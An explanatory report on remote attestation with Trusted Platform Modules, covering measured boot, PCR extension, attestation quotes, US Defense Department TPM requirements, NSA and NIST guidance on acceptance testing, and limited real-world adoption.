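# Remote attestation with Trusted Platform Modules in government computing

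## How does a Trusted Platform Module report a computer's state?

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component inside a computer. It holds cryptographic keys, records the software the computer started, and signs reports of that record for someone elsewhere to check. Checking a computer this way is called remote attestation. A company might use it to decide whether a laptop may join the office network, and a network operator might use it to find out whether someone has altered the firmware of a router in an unattended building. The US Department of Defense has directed its components to buy machines with TPMs since 2014, so many government offices already have the basic hardware.

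The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, developed the TPM. According to its *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024), the group began in 1999 as an alliance to develop the component. The specification has changed many times since, and the current edition of the group's *TPM 2.0 Library* is Version 185, from March 2026.

The TPM is a separate component because an attacker who controls a computer also controls its reply when an administrator asks what it is running. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay call this the "Lying Endpoint" problem in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*. The three work at Juniper Networks, Cisco and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and they wrote the guide for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the Internet's technical standards. A TPM reduces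 the problem. Ordinary software takes the measurements, but the TPM stores them in a form the software cannot rewrite and signs them with a key the software cannot read.

Remote attestation relies mainly on two cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the data produces an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same fingerprint. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation.

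### From the first code to the operating system

A computer starts in stages. A small piece of firmware runs first, prepares the hardware and starts the rest of the firmware. The firmware then finds a boot loader, which loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts everything else. Malicious code in an early stage can interfere with every later one, and security tools that run inside the operating system may never detect it.

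In measured boot, the running stage hashes the next stage and sends the hash to the TPM before handing over control. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023), which sets out the procedure for PCs, defines this process, called measurement, as hashing the component, entering the hash in the TPM, and writing a corresponding entry in a log in the computer's ordinary memory. The hash itself is also usually called a measurement. The processor does most of the hashing because a TPM is typically a slow chip on a slow connection and would otherwise delay the boot.

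Fedorkow and colleagues say that measurements cover program code, configuration (settings that affect security), and credentials (such as the public keys a device uses to approve software). The aim is to measure every piece of code that runs during start-up, because any unmeasured piece could tamper with what follows and leave no trace in the record.

A TPM is passive. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, another Internet Engineering Task Force document, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues stress that a TPM relies on some other component to supply it with values and does not inspect anything itself. Their example is a device with firmware in read-only memory, a boot loader and a kernel. The firmware measures the boot loader, which then measures the kernel. This works only if the boot loader cannot change what the firmware has already recorded about it.

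A verifier has to trust the first code in the chain, because nothing runs before it that could measure it. Engineers call this code the root of trust for measurement. On a PC, it is part of the manufacturer's firmware, and the processor always starts there after a reset. The PC specification also provides for a separate "dynamic" chain, which starts later from its own trusted code, without a restart.

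### The extend rule

Inside the TPM, the measurements go into Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). A TPM has between eight and twenty-four of them, and each is just large enough for one hash. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only "extend" the register, which means that the TPM joins the old value to the new measurement, hashes the pair, and stores the result in place of the old value:

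PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

Here H is the hash function, and the two bars mean "placed end to end". One register can combine thousands of measurements into a single value this way.

In a simplified example, every hash is a three-digit number, and H joins the old value and the measurement into a six-digit number, divides it by 997 and keeps the remainder. The register starts at 000, and the measurements are 412 for the firmware, 275 for the boot loader and 638 for the kernel. The firmware's measurement makes the joined number 000412, and the remainder, 412, becomes the register's new value. The boot loader's measurement then makes 412275, which leaves 514, and the kernel's makes 514638, which leaves 186. Any machine that starts these three components in this order ends with 186 in the register.

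| What the machine starts | After first entry | After second entry | After third entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware 412, boot loader 275, kernel 638 | 412 | 514 | 186 |
| The same, with an altered boot loader (901) | 412 | 143 | 070 |
| Firmware 412, kernel 638, boot loader 275 | 412 | 877 | 912 |

Altering the boot loader changes the final value even if the firmware and kernel are genuine, and so does reordering the three components.

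Now suppose that the attacker who wrote the altered boot loader wants to hide the change. The firmware recorded the loader before running it, so the register already holds 143 by the time the attacker's code has control. The code can add entries but cannot remove them, so to make the register hold 514, it must extend it again. With the toy function this is easy, because extending the register with 085 gives 143085, which leaves a remainder of 514. With SHA-256 the attacker would have to find an input that produces one particular 256-bit value, and the only known approach is to guess, on the order of 2^256 times. This is why *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026), a study of how operating systems use TPMs during boot, can state that a malicious component cannot erase its own traces.

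The older TPM 1.2 uses only SHA-1, a hash function for which researchers have found collisions (two different inputs with the same hash). An attacker who could prepare a genuine-looking component and a malicious one with the same hash would get the malicious one past any verifier. Because of SHA-1's weakness, Fedorkow and colleagues advise using TPM 2.0.

Because order matters, a verifier has to treat the early and late parts of start-up differently. Firmware, boot loader and kernel run in a fixed sequence, so a given software release should always produce the same PCR value, which the verifier can check for. The operating system then starts many programs at once, in an order that varies between boots, so the PCR that records them may never hold the same value twice, even on a healthy machine.

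By convention, different kinds of software go to different registers. The allocation that Fedorkow and colleagues give follows the PC specification:

| PCR | What it records |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | The initial firmware and its drivers (0) and their settings (1) |
| 2 and 3 | Code for add-in devices such as plug-in cards (2) and its settings (3) |
| 4 and 5 | The boot loader (4) and its configuration (5) |
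| 6 | Measurements specific to the manufacturer |
| 7 | The keys and settings that Secure Boot uses to approve the boot loader |
| 8 and 9 | Measurements that the boot loader takes, for instance of parts of the operating system |
| 10 | Measurements that the operating system takes |

On Linux, the entries in PCR 10 can come from the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the kernel that measures files as programs use them after boot.

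Remote attestation alone would need only a few platform configuration registers (PCRs). TPMs have more because PCRs are also used for sealing, in which the TPM releases a secret only when chosen PCRs hold specified values. For example, Windows (through BitLocker) and Linux (through LUKS) can unlock an encrypted drive automatically if the machine has started the expected software. Similar components are grouped in one PCR so that an update to one layer need not affect a secret that depends on another. Sealing happens on the machine itself, without an outside party or a log, so a machine can use its TPM every day without ever attesting to anyone.

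### Recording and blocking

Measured boot is easy to confuse with Secure Boot. Secure Boot is a feature of UEFI, the standard firmware interface of modern PCs, and it restricts which boot programs may run (NSA, 2025). The NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes how it works. The firmware uses certificates it holds to check the signatures on boot software. If a vendor cannot get a program signed, the vendor or the owner can supply a hash of the program instead. A deny list, the DBX, holds the certificates and hashes of software that the machine should no longer accept.

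Measured boot records the software that loads but does not block any of it. If someone installs a boot loader without an approved signature, Secure Boot blocks it, and the computer usually fails to start. Under measured boot alone, the same loader runs normally and the register ends at an unexpected value, which can prompt a response only if a verifier requests it.

Secure Boot allows an old boot loader with a valid signature and a known security flaw to run until somebody adds it to that machine's deny list. Measured boot records exactly which loader ran, so a verifier can reject the machine on the day the flaw becomes public, without first changing anything on the machine. The record is also more precise in general, because it identifies the software that ran, whereas passing Secure Boot shows only that the rules allowed it.

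Many computers use both. PCR 7 records the Secure Boot policy in force, so a remote verifier can find out whether Secure Boot was on and which keys it accepted.

### One attestation exchange

Before assessing a machine, a verifier needs reason to believe that a real TPM in that machine signed the evidence. This depends on two keys. The endorsement key, which is built into the TPM and unique to it, shows that the TPM is real. The TPM's maker usually creates this key during manufacture and issues a certificate for it, and the private half never leaves the TPM. The attestation key signs the evidence.

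tpm2-software's *Remote Attestation Best Known Methods*, a practical guide from an open-source project, describes a typical enrolment. The computer's manufacturer creates an attestation key inside the TPM, together with a certificate that refers to the endorsement key. The owner collects the certificates, either from the TPM's own memory or from the makers' websites, and stores them in the verifier's database along with the measurements that a healthy machine should produce. Owners can also create keys of their own later, and the issue and replacement of all these keys is a considerable job in itself.

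The TPM will not use the attestation key to sign a forged report that software has composed outside the TPM. With a general-purpose signing key, malicious software could write a false report, send it to the TPM as ordinary data, and get back a valid signature.

The verifier must also know which machine the key belongs to. Otherwise a compromised router could identify itself correctly but pass off a report from a healthy router of the same model as its own. For network equipment, Fedorkow and colleagues prevent this by having the manufacturer install a separate identity key and put the same serial number in the certificates for both keys. On a personal computer, a permanent identity that any website could request and check would let outsiders track the owner. PC designs therefore make the link between the keys and the machine harder to reveal without the owner's consent.

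With the keys in place, an exchange runs as follows.

1. The verifier generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the machine with a list of the PCRs it wants to see.
2. Software on the machine passes the request to the TPM. The TPM reads the PCRs, puts their values and the nonce into one data structure, and signs it with the attestation key. The result is a quote.
3. The machine returns the quote and the event log, which is the list of individual measurements kept in ordinary memory.
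4. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, then checks that the nonce is the one it sent. An old nonce suggests that someone is replaying a quote from an earlier and healthier day.
5. The verifier replays the log. It starts from the register's initial value, applies the extend rule to each entry in turn, and compares the outcome with the PCR values in the quote.
6. If they agree, the verifier compares the entries with its reference values, the known-good measurements, which may come from the manufacturer or from the owner's own record of a healthy machine.

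A verifier can also set a limit on how long the reply may take and reject a late one as stale.

The software that sends the quote from the machine does not have to be trustworthy. It can withhold the quote, but the verifier will notice, and any change to the contents invalidates the signature.

The event log is unsigned, and the computer's software can edit it, so the verifier checks the log by replaying it and comparing the result with the PCR value. In the toy example, the machine with the altered boot loader has a PCR value of 070. If the attacker sends a clean log with the entries 412, 275 and 638, the replay gives 186 and the verifier sees the mismatch. If the attacker sends the true log, with 412, 901 and 638, the replay gives 070, but the verifier then finds that 901 is not on its list. The Trusted Computing Group says that the PCRs are used to validate the log, not the other way around.

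When the verifier can compare a value in the quote directly with a known-good value, it needs the log only to work out what went wrong if the two don't match. Later stages vary more, so the verifier always needs the log to check them. It must have every entry that went into the register, including the routine ones, because the replay fails if one is missing.

Booting from a removable drive is recorded in the PCRs, and Fedorkow and colleagues note that one administrator may treat it as a violation and another as an authorised repair. Each verifier therefore needs a policy for judging such entries as well as a list of good values.

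Lacko and Švenda distinguish the correctness of the log from its completeness. A successful replay shows that the log matches what reached the TPM, but not that every component that ran was measured. If no stage hashed a component, it is missing from both the log and the PCR, so the two still match.

### Who does what

The verifier often checks a quote on behalf of another party that needs the result. Birkholz and colleagues defined common names for these parties, and later specifications, including the guide for network equipment, use those names.

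When a laptop tries to join an office network, the laptop is the attester and sends evidence. The server that appraises the evidence is the verifier, and it produces an attestation result. The network switch is the relying party. It admits or refuses the laptop based on the result and may never read a PCR. The manufacturer that vouches for the TPM and its keys is an endorser. A company that publishes the expected measurements of its firmware is a reference value provider. The administrators who write the rules that the verifier and the relying party apply are their owners.

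One organisation can fill several of these roles. A computer maker often acts as both endorser and reference value provider, and a small installation may run the verifier and relying party on the same machine. The roles are still worth distinguishing because someone has to fill each of them. A fleet of laptops with working TPMs has only attesters until someone runs a verifier, obtains reference values and decides what should happen to a machine that fails verification.

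The verifier's result can reach the relying party by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester gets a result from the verifier and presents it to relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier. In both models, the relying party decides whether to trust the machine. The architecture document distinguishes this decision, which it calls trust, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the machine.

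The Trusted Computing Group notes that a laptop or server contains many small computers, such as disk controllers, management controllers and graphics accelerators, often from different suppliers and each with its own firmware. Some have their own root of trust and produce their own evidence. A quote from the main TPM covers only what the host's start-up software measured, so a full account of a complex server may need evidence from several components, with one of them collecting it and passing it on.

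### Where the TPM sits

A discrete TPM is a separate chip, connected to the processor by a bus on the motherboard. An integrated TPM, also called a firmware TPM, is built into the processor or another host chip. It may run on its own small service processor or in a protected mode of the main processor. Both types accept the same commands and produce the same kind of quote, but they fail in different ways.

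The discrete chip stores its secrets physically apart from the processor, and its maker can add layers to the silicon that hinder probing. However, its traffic crosses a bus where an attacker with physical access might place an interposer, a device that reads or alters the signals. Building the TPM into the host chip removes most of that exposure, but the TPM then depends on the host chip to keep its memory separate from everything else that runs there. Integrated TPMs also differ in version and certification between processor makers, so a manufacturer that uses several processor families may prefer one model of discrete chip for all of them.

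A virtual TPM is software that gives a virtual machine the same interface as a physical TPM. The hypervisor (the program that runs the virtual machines) protects it, and it may have no hardware behind it. A quote from a virtual TPM is therefore only as trustworthy as the host, and checking the host requires separate evidence from the host's own root of trust. Developers also use software-only TPMs for testing, where it helps to be able to look inside and read the keys. The Trusted Computing Group advises against using them for real security work because anyone can read those keys.

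### Assumptions behind a valid quote

A quote can pass every check and still mislead if certain things about the world are not as the verifier supposes.

The TPM must be genuine, and it must belong to the machine whose state it reports. The certificates show where the TPM came from. The computer maker is responsible for attaching it to the machine, in the simplest case by soldering it. Fedorkow and colleagues add that the owner should protect the device physically, since moving a real TPM into a counterfeit device could make the counterfeit look authentic.

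The first code in the chain also has to measure correctly, because everything later depends on it. Neither the TPM nor its maker can guarantee this, so the protection has to come from elsewhere, such as memory that nobody can rewrite or firmware that accepts only signed updates.

The link between the processor and the TPM must also deliver the software's measurements unchanged, and the two must reset together. If someone could reset the TPM alone, its registers would return to their starting values while altered software kept running, and that software could then enter the measurements of a healthy boot. The PC specification therefore forbids resetting the TPM without resetting the whole machine.

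The verifier needs a list of known good measurements to compare with those it receives. Even if the list is complete and accurate, a match shows only that the machine started a known, unaltered software package. The owner must decide whether that package is safe and right for the purpose.

Finally, the quote reflects the computer's current state only if nothing relevant has changed since the measurement. The nonce proves that the TPM signed the quote recently, but the measurements in it may be older. If a router has been running since March and responds to a challenge in June, its quote combines a nonce from June with hashes of the boot software it loaded in March.

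## What have governments required, and what do they use the chips for?

The US Department of Defense required TPMs before deciding most of what it would use them for. The requirement is a single paragraph in *Cybersecurity* (2014), which officials usually cite as DoD Instruction 8500.01. The document sets up the department's whole cybersecurity programme, and the TPM paragraph is the twentieth item in a list of general considerations for information technology.

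The requirement covers new servers, desktops, laptops, thin clients, tablets and phones. Each must include a TPM of version 1.2 or higher if one of the department's configuration guides calls for it and the technology is available. The TPM must conform to the Trusted Computing Group's standards, and the vendor must deliver it switched on and ready to set up. An office that buys machines without TPMs when they were available must justify this in writing to the official who authorises the system.

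The department wrote that it was buying the chips "in anticipation of emerging trusted platform module (TPM) product capabilities", and it told the NSA to identify uses, standards and plans. The NSA was to consider using TPMs for device identification, encryption, and checking the integrity of firmware and operating systems. A separate paragraph of the instruction commits the department to continuously monitoring its systems' operational status but does not mention TPMs.

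The requirement has hardly changed since. The department amended the instruction in October 2019 and described the changes as administrative. CSIAC, one of the department's information centres, records new and replaced policies in its *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart*, and the entries from January 2024 to August 2026 show no new version of Instruction 8500.01. The minimum is therefore still TPM 1.2, the older version that relies on SHA-1, although the NSA recommends buying 2.0 or later.

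### The configuration guides

Whether a given machine needs a TPM depends on the Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs). The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which provides IT services to the department, publishes these guides for individual products. Each guide lists settings that administrators must apply and inspectors can check.

The February 2026 guide for Windows Server 2025 requires a server that belongs to a domain, meaning a network with centrally managed accounts, to have a TPM that is enabled and ready for use. STIG Viewer's *Windows Server 2025 domain-joined systems must have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)* (2026) reproduces the rule. DISA rates a violation as medium severity. An archived rule for desktops and laptops, in STIGAview's *Windows 11 domain-joined systems must have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) enabled*, is almost identical. For Windows Server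 2022, Tenable's *Ensure 'Domain-joined systems have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) enabled'* adds that stand-alone machines are exempt and that either version of the TPM is acceptable.

DISA gives the same reason in all three. The Windows feature Credential Guard isolates the secrets that prove a user has logged in, so that malware cannot steal them and use them on other machines. Without a working TPM, Credential Guard keeps its keys in software, where they are less secure.

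To confirm compliance with this DISA rule, an inspector checks whether the TPM is on and ready. The rule doesn't require anyone to request a quote or compare measurements, so a server with an altered boot loader would satisfy it as long as its TPM was working.

### Required and recommended uses

The NSA published *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* in November 2024, more than ten years after the department gave the agency its assignment. The document divides TPM uses into those that STIGs already require, those the NSA recommends, and those that depend on future technology.

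| Use | Status in November 2024 | Who checks the machine's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting login credentials | Required on many devices | Nobody outside the machine |
| Encrypting stored data | Required on many devices, with or without a TPM | Nobody outside the machine |
| Identifying devices for an inventory | Recommended | The inventory system |
| Checking hardware on delivery | Recommended | The receiving department |
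| Watching boot measurements for changes | Recommended | A security product |
| Checking software against vendors' published measurements | Future | A verifier with reference values |
| Continuous integrity monitoring | Future | A verifier that can also control network access |
| Automatic onboarding of new machines | Future | The same, from the first boot |

Both required uses protect secrets on the machine itself. For credentials, administrators must configure Credential Guard on Windows, or a kernel key-storage service on Red Hat Linux, so that a TPM key protects the secrets. Tying the secrets to particular PCR values is optional.

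The usual way to protect stored data is to encrypt the whole disk and seal the key with the TPM, as BitLocker does. The NSA warns that an attacker with physical access may be able to read the key as it travels from a discrete TPM to the processor, and recommends adding a PIN. The NSA also accepts drives that do their own encryption, so an office can meet the requirement for stored data without using its TPMs.

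An office could therefore comply in full and never perform a remote attestation. The NSA states in its document that buying machines with TPMs satisfies Instruction 8500.01, even if the organisation has not used the TPMs. The department requires only the purchase, where a STIG calls for it, but the STIGs' own rules on credentials and stored data also apply.

The NSA is stricter about what counts as a TPM. Discrete and integrated TPMs both satisfy the instruction. A virtual TPM does too if it uses a physical TPM in the host, but a software TPM with no link to security hardware does not. The NSA concedes that this makes the instruction hard to interpret for cloud services, because some providers protect their virtual TPMs with proprietary security hardware instead of a physical TPM.

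The recommended uses involve a second party. The least demanding is asset management, where an organisation uses the TPM to tell its machines apart. The NSA describes three ways to do this. One is to hash the public half of the endorsement key and use the result as an identifier. Windows and Red Hat Linux both have commands for reading the key, but the TPM does not sign messages with it, so the identifier works like an asset tag. Another is to use a certificate from the computer's manufacturer, which can supply the serial number in a standard form for comparison with the one on the case.

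The third way is to create an identity key, the NSA's name for an attestation key, when the machine enters service. This takes more work, but it lets the machine prove it holds the key and sign quotes. The NSA wrote in 2024 that TPMs did not ship with such a key, so the owner has to create one unless the computer's maker adds it.

Boot monitoring is closer to attestation itself. Boot measurements should change rarely and at predictable times, such as after a firmware update, so an unexpected change is worth investigating. The NSA notes that several commercial security products and open-source projects can already monitor for such changes, and that some also assess whether the machine is trustworthy.

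Watching for changes in a machine's measurements has a practical advantage over judging the measurements themselves, because the organisation can compare them with earlier ones and needs no list of good values from the manufacturer. But a machine whose firmware is already malicious when monitoring begins will also produce steady measurements. The organisation therefore needs another reason to believe the machine was sound at the start, which a check on delivery is meant to provide.

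### Checking a machine on delivery

Someone who gets hold of a computer between the factory and the office can replace a part or tamper with the firmware. Organisations typically accept new machines without any technical check for this, according to *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022), a practice guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

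The NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) recommends an automated acceptance test for every new machine. The receiving department checks that Secure Boot is on, that the TPM is enabled and activated, and that the machine has a valid platform certificate that matches its components. The NSA wants purchase contracts to treat any machine that fails the test as defective, so the buyer can return it.

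A platform certificate is a manufacturer's signed statement of what it built. It gives the computer's maker, model and serial number, lists the components inside, and identifies the endorsement certificate of the computer's TPM. Diamond and colleagues print an example from a pilot at HP. The issuer is HP, the TPM is a chip from the German manufacturer Infineon, and the first component listed is an HP chassis. A thief who copies the certificate onto a counterfeit machine gains little, because the counterfeit will have a different TPM.

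Diamond and colleagues built a working version of the test. For Dell and HP laptops it runs roughly as follows.

1. During manufacture, the maker records the components, signs the platform certificate and stores it on the laptop's drive.
2. The buyer's administrator loads the root certificates of the computer maker and the TPM maker into a verification server. These let the server check the makers' signatures later.
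3. When the laptop arrives, the administrator connects it to a quarantined network and starts it from a temporary Linux system on that network, not from its own drive.
4. A program in the temporary system reads the endorsement certificate from the TPM and takes an inventory of the hardware.
5. The server checks the signatures on the endorsement certificate and the platform certificate.
6. The server compares the inventory with the certificate's list by manufacturer, model and serial number.
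7. If everything matches, the administrator enters the laptop in the organisation's asset database and passes it on to its user.

Resellers often add memory or change a drive before delivery, so the NSA wants contracts to require a delta platform certificate from any reseller that alters the hardware. This is a signed amendment that records the change. Together, the original certificate and its amendments should describe the machine that arrives.

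According to the NSA, most business laptops and desktops include a TPM, but buyers typically have to specify one for servers. Most large manufacturers can supply platform certificates, though some also treat these as an optional extra. An office that forgets to order them cannot run the full test. The NSA also suggests starting with a pilot and testing random samples until the process is fully automatic, which implies that testing every machine is too much work at first.

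The NSA says the certificate can help detect counterfeit computers, counterfeit components, swapped components and unauthorised configuration changes. How well it does so depends on how the inventory program identifies the machine's components. In most cases, the components report their own makers, models and serial numbers without signing this information. A careless substitution would show up at once, but a counterfeit part with a copied serial number might not, and a hidden chip that reports nothing would be missing from the inventory.

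Components can prove their identity if their makers give them keys. Seagate gave the NIST project hard drives that each carried their own certificates. The checking program sent a drive a challenge, the drive signed its reply, and the program verified the signature with the drive's public key. The drive could also sign a report of the firmware it was running. The program checked that report against known-good values that the project team had received directly, but an ordinary buyer would have to rely on Seagate to publish them.

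The comparison does not detect malicious firmware in a genuine component, because the component still has the right model and serial number. Partly for this reason, Diamond and colleagues ran a commercial firmware scanner from Eclypsium alongside the certificate check. A stronger check, which they named as a possible extension, would compare the boot measurements with a signed list from the manufacturer. This would depend on manufacturers' support.

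If a supplier delivers a compromised part and the manufacturer installs it without noticing, the certificate will list the part as correct. Acceptance testing is mainly meant to detect changes made to the machine after the manufacturer has signed the certificate.

### What the NIST project demonstrated

NIST set up the project with eight companies and the NSA. Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Seagate supplied hardware or tools for checking it, and the others contributed software for verification, monitoring and record-keeping. The team worked on laptops first and then on servers.

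The second phase was more realistic because Dell and HP supplied laptops with platform certificates that they had created and signed at the factory. At first, the team had to make the certificates for Dell and HP laptops itself. The factory certificates let the team show the whole path from manufacturer to buyer for several makers, though NIST notes in an appendix that not every manufacturer supported every scenario.

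After delivery, the project also used Microsoft's Configuration Manager, a common tool for administering office computers, to run the hardware comparison on laptops in use. Failures appeared on a dashboard, and for some events the system opened an incident record for the security staff.

The team ran modest tests of whether the system would catch a problem. For Intel's tools, they simulated a swapped component by supplying the manufacturer's data for a different machine, and the check failed, as it should. It also failed when they supplied the wrong platform certificate. To test the NSA's software, they enrolled a virtual machine and changed its virtual hardware, and the monitoring system detected the change.

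These results show that the software can compare two lists and report a mismatch. They are little evidence of whether it would catch a skilled attacker who has altered a real machine and is trying to make the lists match. Diamond and colleagues state that they did not run a red-team exercise, in which testers act as such an attacker, and that their analysis could not find every weakness. They also left changes to the operating system out of scope.

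Other tests covered HP's own protections. In one, somebody removed a laptop's cover, and the laptop disabled itself until an administrator unlocked it. Another simulated repeated attempts by software to change firmware settings without authorisation, and the laptop closed the interface for such changes until the next restart. Both defences are useful, but they are specific to HP's products and do not depend on a remote verifier assessing a TPM quote.

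The most instructive part for anyone running a fleet may be the treatment of repairs. When a technician replaces broken memory, the machine no longer matches its certificate, and the next check fails even though nothing is wrong. The project tried several remedies:

- For Dell and HP laptops, the team first created a new certificate after each change and enrolled the machine again. In the second phase it used delta certificates, which the owner of the machine would normally issue.
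- For Intel's system, the administrator uploaded the new configuration to Intel's website, and Intel generated new records.
- For Dell servers, Dell's own technicians recorded the change with special tools, and Dell signed a new list.

All of these can work, but each adds an administrative procedure to a small repair, and the procedure differs between manufacturers. An organisation that skips it will accumulate false alarms. Diamond and colleagues do not report how many false alarms their system produced or how much staff time it took, so the project is evidence that acceptance testing is feasible but gives little indication of how much work it involves.

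### The NSA's own tool

The verification server for the Dell and HP laptops was part of Host Integrity at Runtime and Start-up (HIRS), the NSA's own open-source software. A HIRS program called the provisioner runs on the machine under test and collects the evidence. The server, an attestation certificate authority, examines the evidence and issues a certificate for the machine's attestation key if the machine passes. Administrators decide which checks a machine has to pass.

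Version 1.1 of HIRS added delta certificates to track changes made by resellers. Version 2.0 added firmware checks, for which the server uses a list of measurements signed by the manufacturer. Version 3.0 was a thorough rebuild that dropped support for TPM 1.2, the oldest version that Instruction 8500.01 allows. Machines with that TPM therefore cannot use the current version of the department's best-known attestation tool.

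On the project's page, *Attestation Certificate Authority (ACA) and TPM Provisioning*, the NSA describes HIRS as a prototype meant to encourage interest in TPMs. In March 2026, the page still described the software as being for testing and development and "not intended for production".

This is slightly at odds with the 2023 guide, in which the NSA names HIRS as an example of open-source software that can check platform certificates. An office that wants to test every delivery can use HIRS for a pilot, but for routine work it would need the manufacturers' own tools, a commercial product, or the staff to turn HIRS from a prototype into a dependable service. With machines from three manufacturers, it might need three sets of tools.

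The firmware check works only if the manufacturer provides a signed list of measurements for the device. In 2024 the NSA wrote that few vendors published such lists and that HIRS could not import them automatically. Administrators can upload the files themselves, which is manageable for one model of laptop but less so for a department with many models and regular firmware updates.

### Why continuous monitoring was still a future use

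Continuous integrity monitoring would examine a machine throughout its working life, not just once as acceptance testing does, and would act on the result, for instance by removing the machine from the network when its measurements no longer match. Of the uses the NSA discusses, this is the closest to what people usually mean when they propose remote attestation as a safeguard.

The NSA says that, to use remote attestation, an organisation would need a system that creates identity keys and certificates for its machines, obtains quotes from them and turns the quotes into reports. The system must compare the reports with known-good measurements for firmware and other software, then decide in real time which machines may use the network.

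Products existed in 2024 for several of these jobs, including creating TPM identities and auditing PCRs, but none combined them with the data needed to judge the measurements. The NSA called HIRS the closest proof of concept. HIRS could alert the owner to changes in the hardware, the firmware or certain privileged software, but a person had to decide how to respond. The NSA's assessment covered only products for sale, not any systems that large operators may have built for their own fleets.

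Automatic onboarding, which the NSA calls zero-touch provisioning, is a still more demanding use. A new machine would connect to the network on its first boot and prove its identity. If the network's verifier approved its hardware and software, the machine would receive the operating system for its location and purpose without a technician handling it.

To do this, many organisations would have to divide their networks into separate areas for trusted machines, untrusted machines and machines under repair. The equipment that assigns machines to these areas would have to recognise TPM identities, evaluate quotes, hold up-to-date reference values and enforce the decision. The NSA wrote that this combination of functions was not yet commercially available, and that the systems for repairing rejected machines were not mature enough.

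Missing products are only part of the reason the additional uses remain recommendations. The NSA also says that some of them might reduce device availability unacceptably for some missions. It does not name those uses or give examples, but one possible case is a verifier that controls network access. Such a verifier will sometimes reject a healthy machine, perhaps because a technician has replaced a part or because the manufacturer's list does not yet include a recent firmware update. In an office, somebody loses a morning's work, but on a ship or at a command post, the lockout could do more damage than the attack the verifier was meant to prevent.

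This concern is a reason not to dismiss the slow progress as simple neglect. A department that cannot tolerate false rejections has good reason to wait for better reference values before automating the decision. It could still collect quotes and send alerts to a person without the risk of locking anyone out, which is roughly what the NSA recommends with boot monitoring.

It is less clear how far the department's components have followed the recommendations. The NSA describes TPMs as common on user devices and servers throughout the department, but neither its 2023 guide nor its 2024 document gives the number of machines that produce quotes for a verifier, the share of deliveries that undergo acceptance testing, or the number of machines sent back. These figures can't be inferred from the number of installed TPMs, because a machine can satisfy Instruction 8500.01 without producing quotes or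 undergoing acceptance testing.

The NSA expects more uses of the chips to become requirements as the supporting technology matures, and it has advised offices to start asking for the necessary features in their contracts. This is much the same reasoning as in 2014, although the missing parts are now easier to identify.

### Outside the US defence department

The Department of Defense is unusual in having a general purchasing rule for TPMs. *A Comprehensive Survey of TPM for Defense Systems* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) notes that TPMs are not a universal regulatory requirement even in the United States, although particular government and defence applications may call for them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to process personal data securely but does not specifically require a TPM. A company could use one to help meet this requirement or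 choose another safeguard.

Governments that specify TPMs can cite an international standard rather than an industry group's documents. ISO and IEC adopted TPM 1.2 as a standard in 2009 and TPM 2.0 in 2015.

Ryu and colleagues work at a South Korean research institute, and South Korea's defence procurement agency funded their survey. Their main concern is protecting weapons that fall into enemy hands, rather than office computers like the Pentagon's. They cite the American RQ-170 drone, which they say Iran hijacked and reverse-engineered. To protect such weapons, they look to hardware that guards cryptographic keys and hinders tampering. Remote attestation would be of limited help once such a drone was lost, because its captors could keep it from contacting a verifier.

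## Where does remote attestation run at scale?

Some of the largest cloud companies routinely attest their own servers, and many offices can use a more limited form of attestation through Windows. It is hard to say how many machines this covers, because the available figures for TPMs mostly measure things other than attestation.

### Three different counts

The Trusted Computing Group says that over two billion devices worldwide contain a TPM. Its article is undated but describes trusted computing as twenty-five years old, which suggests a date around 2024. The total counts every device with a TPM, whether or not its owner has ever used it.

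Far fewer figures exist for machines that use a TPM to encrypt their own disks. The best recent data on encryption come from Omnissa's *State of Digital Workspace 2026* (2026), which uses data from millions of devices that organisations managed with the company's software during 2025. About 20% of government desktops had no encryption, compared with between 23% and 28% in banking, high technology, healthcare and media, and more than half in education.

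Roughly 80% of those government desktops had encryption, but an unknown share of the encrypted ones used a TPM for it. Omnissa also counted other kinds of encryption, such as FileVault on Apple computers, and even BitLocker can work without a TPM. The company sells tools for finding unencrypted machines, and it suggests that the figures for banking and healthcare may be too high because many staff there use virtual desktops. There appears to be no public count of disks whose keys a TPM protects.

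There is no public figure of even this quality for machines whose quotes a remote party evaluates and acts on. According to Microsoft, administrators who use Intune, its service for managing office devices, can see which of their computers lack a suitable TPM or have failed attestation. Microsoft could presumably add up these results across its customers, but it does not appear to have published a total.

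The Intune settings also show how easy it is to confuse the three counts. Microsoft's *Device compliance settings for Windows in Intune* describes a "Trusted Platform Module" rule that accepts any PC reporting a TPM version above zero. Another rule checks whether the system drive is encrypted. Only a separate group of "device health" rules relies on remote attestation. An organisation that has switched on only the version check could truthfully say that it requires TPMs on every PC.

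### Signs of low use

Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck's 2026 review of 110 research publications, *Evolution of Remote Attestation*, describes the adoption of attestation in "zero trust" systems as limited. Zero trust is an approach to security that judges each request for access on the user's identity and the device's condition, wherever the request comes from. Attestation should be attractive to organisations that adopt this approach, because most get the device's condition from software running on the device, which leaves them exposed to the "Lying Endpoint" problem.

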